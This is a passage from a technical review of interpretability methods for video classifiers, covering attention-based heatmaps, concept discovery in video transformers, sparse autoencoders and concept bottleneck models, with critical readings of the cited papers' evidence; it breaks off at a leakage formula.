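The same procedure works on a video transformer in which every token can attend to every other token in the clip. A single table covers all positions and times. *Emoception* (Xia, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure on ViViT, one such model, to show which parts of gameplay footage affect its predictions about a player's excitement.

MatchVision and SoccerMaster split attention into two steps to save computation. With 30 frames of 196 patches each, joint attention would compare about 35 million pairs of tokens. Comparing patches only within their own frame, and then each patch only with the same position in other frames, takes about 1.3 million. Elsharkawi and colleagues therefore adapted the method, under the name Chefer-T:

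1. Run the classifier and save every attention matrix and its gradient for the label.
2. For each frame, build a spatial table with the update rule above.
3. Combine this table with the attention of the pooling head, the part of the network that summarises a frame's patches. This gives one heatmap per frame.
4. For each patch position, build a 30 × 30 temporal table in the same way. Include the attention between frames in the final classifier.
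5. Average the temporal tables to get one weight per frame.
6. Rescale each frame's heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and multiply it by the frame's weight.

The formulas for steps 5 and 6 are:

w_t = (1 / NT) Σₚ Σ_t′ Rₚ[t′, t]

Ĥ_t = MinMax(H_t) × w_t / max(w)

N is the number of patch positions, T is the number of frames, and Rₚ[t′, t] is the relevance of frame t to frame t′ at position p. H_t is the spatial heatmap from step 3.

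Averaging over positions discards the location of the information that moved between frames. Suppose the ball in frame 4 affects the decision only because temporal attention carries information about it to frame 10. Chefer-T can give frame 4 a higher weight, but that weight brightens whatever frame 4's own heatmap already marks, which may be the TV panel rather than the ball.

The rescaling also distorts temporal IoU. For example, two frames may have equal weights but different heatmaps. One heatmap marks only four of the 196 patches, at full brightness, so its average is about 0.02. The other is spread across the frame and averages 0.5. The cut-off is half the highest average, or 0.25, so only the second frame counts as important. A model that locates the ball precisely in one frame could therefore lose credit for that frame.

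Elsharkawi and colleagues found that Chefer-T improved temporal IoU only marginally over the original method, and concluded that temporal attention carries little information about the right moment. The averaging and rescaling could also explain the small improvement. They also argue that finding the same failures in three models rules out explanations specific to one model. But all three use encoders from the SigLIP family, and variants of one attribution method produced all the heatmaps, so a flaw in that method would affect the results for all three.

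### Reading attention directly

*STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024), short for spatio-temporal attention attribution, uses a much simpler procedure. It averages the attention weights from a transformer's last layer over the heads. Averaging over patches as well gives a score for each frame, and the weights of individual patches give a heatmap. The method uses no gradients, so the result is the same for every label, and it ignores all earlier layers.

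STAA's main advantage is speed. On TimeSformer, it took 0.16 seconds per clip, compared with 5.59 seconds for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 46.83 seconds for LIME. In a streaming test, explanations took 100 to 150 milliseconds, slightly over the 100 milliseconds Wang and Liu cite as the definition of real time.

Its accuracy is much less certain. The raw heatmaps flickered and often covered the whole picture, so Wang and Liu set every value less than one standard deviation above the frame's average to zero. This raised their faithfulness score from 0.190 to 0.844, compared with 0.769 for SHAP and 0.525 for LIME. However, the printed formula for the score is 1 minus the average change in the prediction after masking the most important regions. Under that formula, a score near 1 means a small change, but the paper describes it as a sign of a large one. If the formula is right, the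 raw heatmaps were the best of the four and the cleaned ones the worst. Wang and Liu also applied LIME to a separate image model instead of TimeSformer, which makes that comparison less reliable.

In Wijayasingha's later comparison of frame rankings, STAA did worse than random order. Its insertion AUC (higher is better) was 0.468 on V-JEPA 2 and 0.385 on TimeSformer, compared with 0.572 and 0.460 for random order. The comparison favours Wijayasingha's own search, but that doesn't explain why STAA scored below random. STAA may have done worse because neighbouring frames receive similar attention, so its top-ranked frames are near-duplicates, while a random selection covers more of the clip.

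### A test that involves the model

Comparing a heatmap with a set of boxes does not show how the classifier responds when the evidence changes. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore report faithfulness separately from how well an attribution matches an action's time span. Han and Kim went further by testing, in their heart-ultrasound models, whether overlap with an expert's outline indicates that a model depends on the outlined region.

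They replaced three regions in every frame of the clip: the ventricle, an unrelated control region of the same size, and the region that the attribution marked outside the ventricle. They also scored random maps to measure how much overlap to expect by chance.

| | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
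| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the marked region mattered | 62% | 13% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 |

The two models had similar overlap scores, but R(2+1)D depended on the ventricle far more than VideoMAE did. VideoMAE's maps came from the 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues, which is closely related to Chefer-T. They matched the expert's outline almost as well in the cases where replacing the ventricle made no difference as they did overall. Those maps were plausible, but the test gave no evidence that they were faithful. Han and Kim argue that deletion tests don't settle whether maps are faithful, because the attribution determines what is deleted.

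The soccer boxes would allow the same test. Take the throw-in for which MatchVision's heatmap highlighted the TV panel. An engineer could replace the players' boxes in all 30 frames, then the panel, then a control region of the same size for each, and compare the drops in the score for "throw-in":

| Players matter more than control | Panel matters more than control | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
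| No | Yes | The heatmap is right, and the model uses a shortcut |
| Yes | No | The model uses the right evidence, and the heatmap is wrong |
| Yes | Yes | The model uses both, and the heatmap is incomplete |
| No | No | The model uses something else, or either cue is enough |

In Han and Kim's study, the pattern in the top row was rare. VideoMAE depended on the marked region but not on the ventricle in 3.3% of cases, and R(2+1)D did so in 4.8%. The pattern could be more common in soccer broadcasts, which have many captions and replays.

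A replacement that has no effect is harder to interpret. Han and Kim point out that a model might get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle, or rely only on the ventricle's position or brightness. In the throw-in clip, either the players or the panel might be enough to predict the label, just as either of two duplicate frames can be. Replacing both at once would test this.

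## Concepts found inside video transformers

TCOW is a video transformer that tracks one chosen object through a clip. If a ball drops into a pot and someone slides the pot away, TCOW can keep marking the ball's position even though the ball is no longer visible. It can't use the ball's colour or texture at that point, so it probably follows the pot. A heatmap could mark the pot, but it wouldn't show whether TCOW represents pots, bowls and boxes in the same way, as containers. Comparing the heatmap with annotated bounding boxes, as Elsharkawi and colleagues did for soccer, can only check for evidence that people thought of in advance.

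*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) presents Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), a method that searches a trained network for patterns that recur across videos, without labels for them. Kowal and colleagues applied it to TCOW and to a VideoMAE classifier for Something-Something V2. An earlier paper, *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019), traced which kernels of a 3D convolutional network were most active for a label. Kowal and colleagues argue that single neurons can't capture everything a network represents, so their concepts can combine many features.

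### From features to concepts

VTCD runs on 30 randomly chosen videos and treats every attention head in every layer separately. It uses each head's keys, because earlier work found that they form the most meaningful clusters. There are three steps:

1. Divide each video into about 12 connected regions of space and time in which the keys are similar. These regions are called tubelets. A hand moving from left to right might form one.
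2. Average the keys in each tubelet, which gives one list of numbers per tubelet.
3. Cluster the tubelets from all the videos. Each cluster is a concept.

Tubelets follow the boundaries in the network's features. Older methods for photographs divide the image by its pixels, so they might separate a hand from its sleeve because the colours differ, even if the network represents both as one thing.

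The clustering step uses convex non-negative matrix factorisation. Ordinary non-negative factorisation requires data without negative numbers, but a transformer's features can be negative. The convex version solves

minimise ‖T − TGC‖², with no negative entries in G or C

In the usual form of the method, each column of T is a tubelet. The entries in each column of G add up to 1, so each column of TG is a weighted average of tubelets, which is the centre of a concept. For example, if two hand tubelets have features (4, −2) and (2, 0) and each has a weight of 0.5, the centre is (3, −1). C contains the weight of each concept in each tubelet. VTCD chooses the number of concepts with a silhouette score, which measures how much closer tubelets are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

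### Why masking one concept changes so little

Masking a concept, which means setting the features in its tubelets to zero and running the rest of the network, usually has little effect in a transformer, so it is a poor way to measure the concept's importance. Each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, that all later layers receive. If two heads follow the same hand, later layers still receive the information when one of them is masked.

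In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) gives a simple example from ViViT, which correctly labelled two videos as "bowling". Zeroing the 10% of tokens that contributed most to this label lowered the label's raw score from 17.00 to 16.66 in a video of a strike, and from 16.52 to 16.50 in one of a gutter ball. ViViT clearly had enough evidence left, although this is only one pair of videos and Chereddy removed tokens instead of concepts.

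Kowal and colleagues therefore mask a large random selection of concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeat this 4,000 times (8,000 for TCOW). The importance of concept i is

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (D − Dₖ) × 1[i is masked in run k]

K is the number of runs, D is the network's performance without masking, and Dₖ is its performance in run k. The last factor is 1 if run k masked concept i and 0 otherwise.

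Suppose concepts A and B both follow the hand, C is irrelevant, and performance falls by 0.5 only when A and B are both masked. Masking one concept at a time would make both A and B look useless. If each concept instead has an even chance of being masked, there are eight equally likely combinations. Two of them mask both A and B, so A and B each score 2 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.125. One of those two also masks C, so C scores 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. The useful concepts rank higher, but the irrelevant one doesn't score zero, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

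### Testing the ranking

To check the ranking, Kowal and colleagues removed concepts from most to least important and then in the opposite order. Their baseline used random crops of the video instead of tubelets and ranked concepts by masking one at a time. The numbers below summarise how well each network performed during removal.

| | TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
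|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, masked singly | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, random masking | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| VTCD | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

On VideoMAE, the score for removing the most important concepts first fell from 0.240 to 0.094, but more than half of this improvement came from random masking alone. On TCOW, nearly all of the improvement came from the tubelets. Both random masking and tubelets seem to help, though the test somewhat favours the ranking because the test and the ranking both work by zeroing concepts.

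Removing up to 70% of the least important concepts even raised VideoMAE's accuracy. Kowal and colleagues applied this by pruning whole heads. They ranked the heads on training videos from six classes that involve spills, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and tested the network on new videos from the same classes. Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by 33%. With half the heads removed, accuracy was 37.8%.

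This shows that the ranking carries over to new videos, but not that the pruned network is a better classifier. Accuracy on spill videos can rise because pruning removed the network's evidence for the other 168 classes. A model that labeled every video "spilling" would also do well on this kind of test. Anyone who wanted a spill detector would need to know how often the pruned network falsely reports a spill, but the paper gives no accuracy for the other classes.

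### What TCOW follows

TCOW's early layers mostly contain concepts for fixed positions in the video. Concepts in the middle layers cover containers and collisions, and some in late layers follow objects that are out of sight. The most important concept overall, in layer 5, covers the target together with objects that look similar. The second, in layer 9, follows the target throughout the video. Kowal and colleagues infer that TCOW first identifies possible distractors and then uses this information to track the right object. The ranking shows that both concepts matter, but it doesn't show that the second depends on the first. They could test this by masking the first concept and checking whether the second still follows the target.

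Because TCOW's training videos are synthetic, the true outline of every object is known. This allowed a direct check of some concepts, using overlap (IoU) with the outlines:

| | Container | Object blocking the view | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best concept, random crops | 43.3% | 31.5% | 3.0% |
| Best concept, VTCD | 73.8% | 69.7% | 19.2% |
| TCOW's own output | 78.2% | 76.8% | 36.8% |

Kowal and colleagues emphasise that VTCD reaches up to 94% of TCOW's own performance, but that figure is for containers, and the figure for the target is 52%. They also needed the true outlines to pick the best concept. So there is good evidence that TCOW represents the pot, but weaker evidence that VTCD has found how TCOW represents the ball inside.

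In VideoMAE, the top concept for "dropping something into something" covers the object until it falls, then both the object and its container. The second concept covers only the container, in a ring around the object. These two concepts could help separate this label from "dropping something behind something". A heatmap would probably highlight the same area for both labels.

### Concepts shared by four models

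Kowal and colleagues then looked for concepts that several networks share. They compared TCOW, the VideoMAE classifier, a VideoMAE trained without labels, and InternVideo, a video-and-text model. They calculated the overlap (IoU) for each set of four concepts, one from each network. Using the most important 15% of concepts for two classes, they found 40 sets with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets.

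The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a set had to exceed 15% to be included, so the average of the selected sets was bound to be far above the overall one. A better comparison would count how many sets pass the threshold when each network's concepts are replaced with random tubelets. Overlap also shows only that the concepts cover the same places. Concepts for fixed positions could overlap in all four networks even if they were unrelated to the action.

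Every network except TCOW had concepts that follow hands, which makes sense because TCOW's synthetic training videos show only objects. The VideoMAE trained without labels still had concepts for containers. Concepts from the other three networks could also outline moving objects in DAVIS, a separate set of real videos, with an average overlap of 43% to 46%.

### Scoring a concept by its direction

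A different approach represents a concept as a direction in the network's feature space. Kim and colleagues developed these concept activation vectors for image classifiers. An engineer collects examples of the concept and some random examples, passes both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their features. The vector v at right angles to the boundary points towards the concept. The concept's effect on a label is the directional derivative of the label's score p:

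I = lim (ε → 0) [p(f + εv) − p(f)] / ε = ∇p · v

Here f is the list of features for one video, and ∇p lists the score's slope with respect to each feature. If the slopes are (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the features slightly towards the concept would therefore raise the score.

*Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced 3D ACE, which uses this to score automatically found concepts. Ji, Wang and Kato (2023) published a longer version under the same title. The method cuts 200 videos per class into pieces of three sizes, based on the pixels, and groups the pieces into 25 clusters. A cluster's score is the share of the class's videos in which the derivative is positive. For "bending back", the two highest-scoring concepts (0.94 and 0.89) mainly covered the body and the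 bending movement. The two lowest scored 0.26 and 0.25.

A score of 0.94 means that the concept had a positive effect, of any size, in 94% of videos. Ji and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect what the networks rely on by starting from blank videos and adding the pieces that belonged to five concepts. The networks chose among ten Kinetics-700 classes.

| Accuracy with | C3D | R3D | I3D |
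|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest-scoring concepts | 58.5% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Five random concepts | 55.8% | 41.3% | 56.7% |
| Five lowest-scoring concepts | 52.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| Full video | 79.6% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

The high-scoring concepts did better than random ones, but only by 3 to 5 points. With 480 test videos, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Removing the two highest-scoring concepts from R3D's videos reduced accuracy slightly less than removing two random ones (to 66.3% rather than 64.4%). Most of the accuracy seems to depend on how much of the video is visible, so the results support a weaker claim than Ji and colleagues' conclusion that they have revealed which concepts the networks focus on.

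In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) let people choose the concepts and compared still and moving versions of them. They studied the label "playing tennis" in Video Swin Transformer, using an object detector to crop players, rackets and balls from Kinetics-400 videos. They made static concept clips by repeating one crop, and dynamic ones by following the object from frame to frame.

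Saha and colleagues measured how often each concept raised the score relative to the others. The static concepts were hard to distinguish from a random one, especially in the early layers. The dynamic concepts became much more important in later layers, and when the two versions were compared directly in the last layer, the network responded only to the dynamic one. They conclude that movement matters more than appearance for this label.

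The result of the direct comparison has a simpler explanation. Frozen clips are unlike the clips a video network is trained on, as Huang and colleagues found with C3D. A vector that separates moving rackets from frozen ones might represent little more than "the picture changes", which is true of every tennis video. Moving clips of something unrelated, such as a flag in the wind, would be a better control. The experiment also covers only one label and one network.

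### What clustering leaves to the observer

VTCD and 3D ACE return groups of regions, and a person has to decide what the regions in each group have in common. VideoMAE's top concept for dropping an object could be "dropping", "the thing in the hand" or "wherever the hand was last". These names lead to different predictions about new videos. If "the thing in the hand" is right, for example, the concept should also appear when somebody holds an object without letting go. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats interpretations of features in image models as hypotheses to test by changing the features, and this approach seems right for video concepts too.

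Automatic naming doesn't remove the problem. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) warns that a language model attached to a video encoder can describe a scene fluently from its own knowledge, even if the encoder represents little of the scene. *TraCE* avoids manual labels by clustering the paths of moving points, but the reader still has to interpret the clusters.

VTCD favours compact regions, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with concepts spread across the picture. For example, *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2 represent camera movement well, but VTCD could easily miss it. An engineer who finds no concept for camera movement therefore can't conclude that the network ignores it.

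The number of clusters also affects which concepts people find. Hands and plates may end up in one concept if there are too few clusters, while too many split left and right hands into separate concepts, and each may seem less important because the other can replace it. 3D ACE uses 25 clusters for every class. VTCD chooses the number from the data but still needs manual settings for tubelet shape.

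### Sparse features that flicker

Sparse autoencoders replace clusters with a large dictionary of features. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on representations from the image model DINOv2 and from VideoMAE. An autoencoder turns the 768 numbers for a patch into 6,144, one per feature, sets all but the 64 largest to zero, and approximately reconstructs the original numbers from these 64. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

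On video, the autoencoder's features switch on and off between frames. A feature for a hand pushing an object may be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6, because a tiny change in the picture can alter which 64 features are the largest. The correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames averaged 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the original DINOv2 features. Training the autoencoder to activate similar features at the same position in successive frames, and organising its dictionary into two levels, raised the correlation to as much as 0.462. But the reconstruction then captured only 28% of the variation in the original features, down from 45%.

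Dokme and Vishwanath also trained a linear classifier to recognise actions from the sparse features. In one version, zeroing its ten most heavily weighted features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random features had no effect. Oddly, zeroing the top hundred lowered accuracy only to 16.1%. These results explain only the added classifier's decisions, because DINOv2 and VideoMAE did not classify the actions themselves.

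Dokme and Vishwanath's most useful warning is that a popular score for whether each feature has a single meaning depends on which model is used to measure similarity. The score normally measures whether the clips that activate a feature are similar according to the model being studied. Measured this way, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. When Dokme and Vishwanath measured similarity with CLIP instead, both models scored about 0.68, so the original gap is weak evidence that VideoMAE is far easier to interpret.

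### Motion or a series of positions

Even a stable feature that responds to leftward movement may not represent movement. It may respond to objects near the left edge, where objects moving left tend to end up. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, designed a test that separates the two. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background, with starting points chosen so that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's position then has the same average activation in every frame, so on average its covariance with the ball's motion is zero:

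C = (1/T) Σₜ ψₜ (τₜ − τ̄)

Here T is the number of frames, ψₜ is the feature's activation in frame t, τₜ is a property of the motion such as speed, and τ̄ is the average of τₜ over the clip. Suppose the speeds in three frames are 0, 1 and 2. A position feature with an average activation of 0.2 in each frame gives 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0. A speed feature with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a sum of 0.2, which divided by the three frames is a covariance of about 0.07.

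The test flagged 62 of 8,192 sparse features in V-JEPA 2, 109 of 6,144 in a VideoMAE classifier, and none in DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. A flagged feature depends on more than the current frame, but it need not represent movement. In principle, it could depend on the frame's position in the clip.

To find out whether the networks use these features, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich erased them and measured accuracy on Something-Something V2. For comparison, they erased the same number of features chosen either at random or from those that had shown no sign of responding to motion.

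| Accuracy after erasing | VideoMAE | V-JEPA 2 | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.9% | 68.1% | 49.5% |
| Flagged features | 57.2% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| Apparently static features | 60.2% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| Random features | 60.2% | 56.2% | 49.0% |

Only VideoMAE depended most on the features flagged as responding to motion. Erasing the apparently static features did more damage to V-JEPA 2 than erasing the flagged ones. The test may have missed features for kinds of motion that a single ball can't show. It is also possible that the last layers compute movement from a series of positions, such as a cup on the left in one frame and on the right in a later one. A probe on top of DINOv2 presumably works this way, since DINOv2 has no motion features.

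*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) gives another reason why single features may be the wrong place to look. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2 spread the direction of movement over dozens of dimensions, and changing it requires adjusting many of them together. Direction becomes readable about a third of the way through the network, and information about physical events weakens towards the output. An engineer who searches the last layer for a single "moving left" feature could therefore find nothing, even if the network represents direction well.

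## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the concepts before training, so nobody has to search the finished network for them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for photographs in 2020, and researchers have since built several versions for video. The model computes its label only from the concept scores, and supporters argue that this makes its explanations faithful. But a score named "bench" can contain information beyond whether there is a bench in the video.

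### From concept scores to a label

In its simplest form, the model has two stages:

z = W_C x

ŷ = softmax(W_A z)

Here x is the list of features that a video network extracts from the clip, z contains one score per concept, and ŷ contains the confidence in each label. W_C and W_A are tables of learned weights. Suppose a model has only three concepts and has to choose between "bench press" and "squat":

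| Concept | Score | Weight for "bench press" | Contribution | Weight for "squat" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting movement | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bench | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gym | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 3.30 | | 1.05 |

Softmax turns these totals into a confidence of 0.90 in "bench press". The contributions are the explanation, and they add up exactly to the label's total. A person can also change a concept score by hand and recompute the label, which researchers call an intervention. Setting "bench" to zero lowers the total for "bench press" to 2.10 and the confidence to 0.74. But the table does not show why "bench" scored 0.8, because that number comes from a deep network.

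### A vocabulary from baseball viewers

Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, took their concepts from people who watch baseball. They recruited 150 people who knew the game well enough to pass a screening survey. These viewers labelled 2,000 twelve-second clips as a strike, ball, foul, out or ball in play, and wrote down why each label applied. Software called CoDEx then turned the explanations into a vocabulary:

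1. Cut the sentences into phrases such as "the batter hit the ball".
2. Search every explanation for each phrase, in case the first step missed it.
3. Group phrases that have similar wording and occur with similar labels. Wording alone would merge a ball inside the strike zone with a ball outside it.
4. Select the most informative groups one at a time, until they contain 90% of the information that all the groups together provide about the label.

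This reduced 1,885 phrases to 78 concepts. CoDEx produced 62 concepts for a second dataset of 2,020 everyday videos in ten categories, such as cooking and news.

The concept bottleneck reached 68.16% accuracy on baseball, compared with 68.42% for an ordinary classifier, and 61.42% on the everyday videos, compared with 61.66%. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. A version with an attention layer, which gives each concept an importance score, did about as well as the ordinary classifier on both datasets. In a user study, participants chose the best of four explanations for a clip's label: concepts from the attention version, concepts from the version without attention, single words, and random common concepts. They chose the attention version's concepts 68% of the time for baseball and 57% of the time for the everyday videos.

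The second stage of this model is harder to interpret than the sum in the bench press example because the concept scores pass through a fully connected network, which Jeyakumar and colleagues describe as a black box. Replacing this network with a plain weighted sum lowered performance by 1.4 points on baseball and 1.7 on the everyday videos.

The concepts also record what viewers mentioned, which can differ from what happened. If a viewer explains a foul without mentioning the batter's swing, the training data mark the swing as absent. A low score for a swing might therefore mean only that viewers seldom mention it when explaining clips like this one.

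### Movement as clusters of body poses

Movements are often hard to put into words. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a torso twisting during a baseball swing. Their system, DANCE, describes movement with short sequences of body poses instead. Software picks out key moments in the training videos, estimates the positions of the person's joints around each one, and groups similar sequences. Each group becomes a movement concept, and users see its most typical sequence as a moving stick figure.

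GPT-4o names the objects and scenes that usually accompany each action, and a video-and-text model estimates how well each name matches each training video. DANCE first learns to predict all three kinds of concept from the features of a frozen VideoMAE network. It then learns the weights from concepts to labels, whereas CoDEx's model learns both stages together.

Lee and colleagues compared DANCE with an ordinary classifier on the same VideoMAE network, using four collections of human actions:

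| Accuracy | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Bottleneck with movements described in words | 89.9% | 97.7% | 65.3% | 83.7% |

The last row uses the same objects and scenes as DANCE, so it is good evidence that poses describe movement better than GPT-4o's phrases do.

In a user study, participants compared DANCE's explanations with those from two other concept bottlenecks and from VTCD, which finds concepts in an already trained network. More than 70% of the responses favoured DANCE in each comparison. In a second study, participants rated how well a concept matched the movements in six clips that activated it. DANCE's pose concept averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for an expert-defined concept and 2.3 for one from GPT-4o. But the study used only one randomly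 chosen concept per method, so the ratings may reflect those particular concepts as much as the methods.

DANCE also separates movement from scenery less completely than its explanations imply. It uses the pose estimator only to label its training videos. When it classifies a new video, it predicts the movement concepts from VideoMAE's features, which also contain information about the scenery. If nearly every lifting movement in training takes place near a bench, the presence of a bench can raise the score for "lifting", but the user would still see a stick figure lifting its arms.

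Playing a video backwards changes the movement but keeps the scenery, so it helps check whether DANCE's movement scores respond to movement. When Lee and colleagues reversed a video of someone bowing, DANCE changed its label to "burpee" and attributed the new label to movements that resemble standing up. This suggests that the scores do respond to movement, though it is only one example.

### Following each concept through a video

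MoTIF, the system in *Concepts in Motion*, keeps a separate record of each concept over time. It divides a video into windows of 8 to 32 frames. Given sample windows from the training videos and their class names, the vision-language model Qwen3 lists the objects and actions as phrases. MoTIF then measures how closely each window of a new video matches each of these phrases.

It applies attention across time to one concept at a time. The score for "paddle" in one window can draw on "paddle" in the other windows, but not directly on "kayak". A weighted sum then gives a label score ℓₜ for each window t, and the model combines the windows:

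ℓ = τ log Σₜ exp(ℓₜ / τ)

The number τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1, window scores of 5, 1 and 1 give about 5.04, so the result depends almost entirely on the first window. The explanation lists how much each concept contributes to each window and to the whole video.

MoTIF's developers tested it on Breakfast, a collection of long cooking videos, and three collections of shorter clips. These are the results with their largest video encoder, alongside published results for ordinary classifiers:

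| Accuracy | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoTIF | 87.5% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 40.4% |
| Bottleneck that averages over time | 75.8% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% |
| TSM | 59.1% | 73.5% | 95.9% | 61.7% |
| VideoMAE V2 | – | 88.1% | 99.6% | 76.8% |

The ordinary classifiers use different encoders, so the table can't show how much the bottleneck itself lowers accuracy. Still, the 36-point gap to VideoMAE V2 on Something-Something V2 is hard to explain by the encoder alone. MoTIF can learn order when the task requires it. On artificial sequences that differed only in order, its accuracy was 87.0%, and it fell to 21.1% when the sequences were shuffled. Yet shuffling the windows of real Something-Something V2 clips lowered the accuracy of a smaller version of MoTIF only from 30.0% to about 27%, so most of its correct answers apparently didn't require the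 windows to be in order.

Eight raters compared explanations that listed concepts for the whole video with explanations that also linked some concepts to a particular time window. They preferred the version with the time window in 55.6% of 72 ratings and the version without it in 23.6%, and the rest were ties. This supports showing when a concept mattered, but the study didn't test whether the timing helped anyone predict or check the model's behaviour.

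### When concepts mix

MoTIF's explanation makes sense only if the number called "bow" represents a bow throughout the calculation. A version with ordinary attention, which mixes all the concepts, was up to 10.1 points more accurate on Something-Something V2. But for a video of archery, its most important concepts were "frown" and "face", and every other concept fell almost to zero. The model presumably still used the archery, but the names no longer described what the numbers represented.

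In standard MoTIF, concepts influence one another only through a step that rescales them together. Another version, MoTIF-ST, adds limited attention between concepts in the same window. To measure the mixing, the developers raised one concept's input by 0.1. Across 100 videos and 16 concepts per video, the average change in the other concepts was 0.14% of the change in the edited one for standard MoTIF and 6.82% for MoTIF-ST.

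A user of the standard version can treat the credit for "paddle" as coming almost entirely from the paddle score. With MoTIF-ST, some of that credit may come from "kayak", so the user also has to look at the attention between concepts. MoTIF-ST scores only 1.5 points higher than the standard version on Something-Something V2, and slightly lower on Breakfast and HMDB51.

If the ratio is an average per concept, as its definition suggests, even 0.14% means that 2,000 other concepts would together change 2.8 times as much as the edited one. These changes could largely cancel out in the label's score, but the measurement doesn't show whether they do. It also starts from the finished concept scores, so it can't show whether "bow" was high because of a bow or because the encoder recognised an archery range.

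### Readable concepts with an unreadable second stage

*Drop the Details, Get the Gist* puts less emphasis on keeping the concepts separate. Its model scores thousands of phrases for each six-second segment of a video, keeps the best matches, and passes the sequence to an ordinary transformer. The phrases come from written descriptions of the steps in the training videos. On YouCook2, which has 89 types of recipe, the best version reached 89.5%. The same kind of transformer reached 90.7% using the original video features. On 44 household activities, the two scored 93.5% and 94.3%.

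Full sentences, verb phrases, and simple lists of objects and actions all gave similar accuracy. A vocabulary of 1,895 general cooking terms, which a language model produced without seeing the dataset, still reached 86.6%. There was no user study.

The transformer first compresses the concept scores into 512 numbers per segment, so no concept has a readable weight. To explain a label, the researchers set one concept to zero throughout the video and measured how much the confidence fell. This is post-hoc attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels, and it has the known problem of understating the importance of features that duplicate each other. In a video of miso soup, removing the highest-ranked concept changed the confidence by only about 0.007. The top two concepts both described dissolving miso, one in soup and the other in boiling broth, so each could probably make up for the other's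 removal.

The method was more informative about a video of bulgogi that the model labelled as galbi, another Korean beef dish. Removing phrases about galbi or short ribs raised the model's confidence in bulgogi. A cook could look at those scenes and judge whether the mistake was reasonable.

### What a concept score can hide

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti, Harbron and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "leakage" for unintended information in the concepts that a model exploits to predict the label. Suppose the baseball model scores "the batter swung" at 0.91 before fouls and 0.97 before strikes. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage could use a threshold of 0.94 to tell fouls from strikes. The explanation would then attribute the decision to the swing, although a swing alone can't distinguish a foul from a strike.

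*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage like this is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the small differences in the baseball example, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage can still occur.

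A large vocabulary allows more leakage. Suppose a video has two features, a and b, and two phrases have scores of a + b and a − b. Adding the scores gives 2a and subtracting them gives 2b, so the second stage can recover both features whatever the phrases are called. Encoders of this kind typically produce around a thousand features, and the scores for thousands of varied phrases could preserve nearly all of them. When the model in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* kept all 8,973 object and action scores, its accuracy on YouCook2 fell to 73.7%, so it evidently didn't use the leaked information well, although the design allows it to.

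One way to measure leakage is to ask whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

Λ = max(A_model − A_true, 0)

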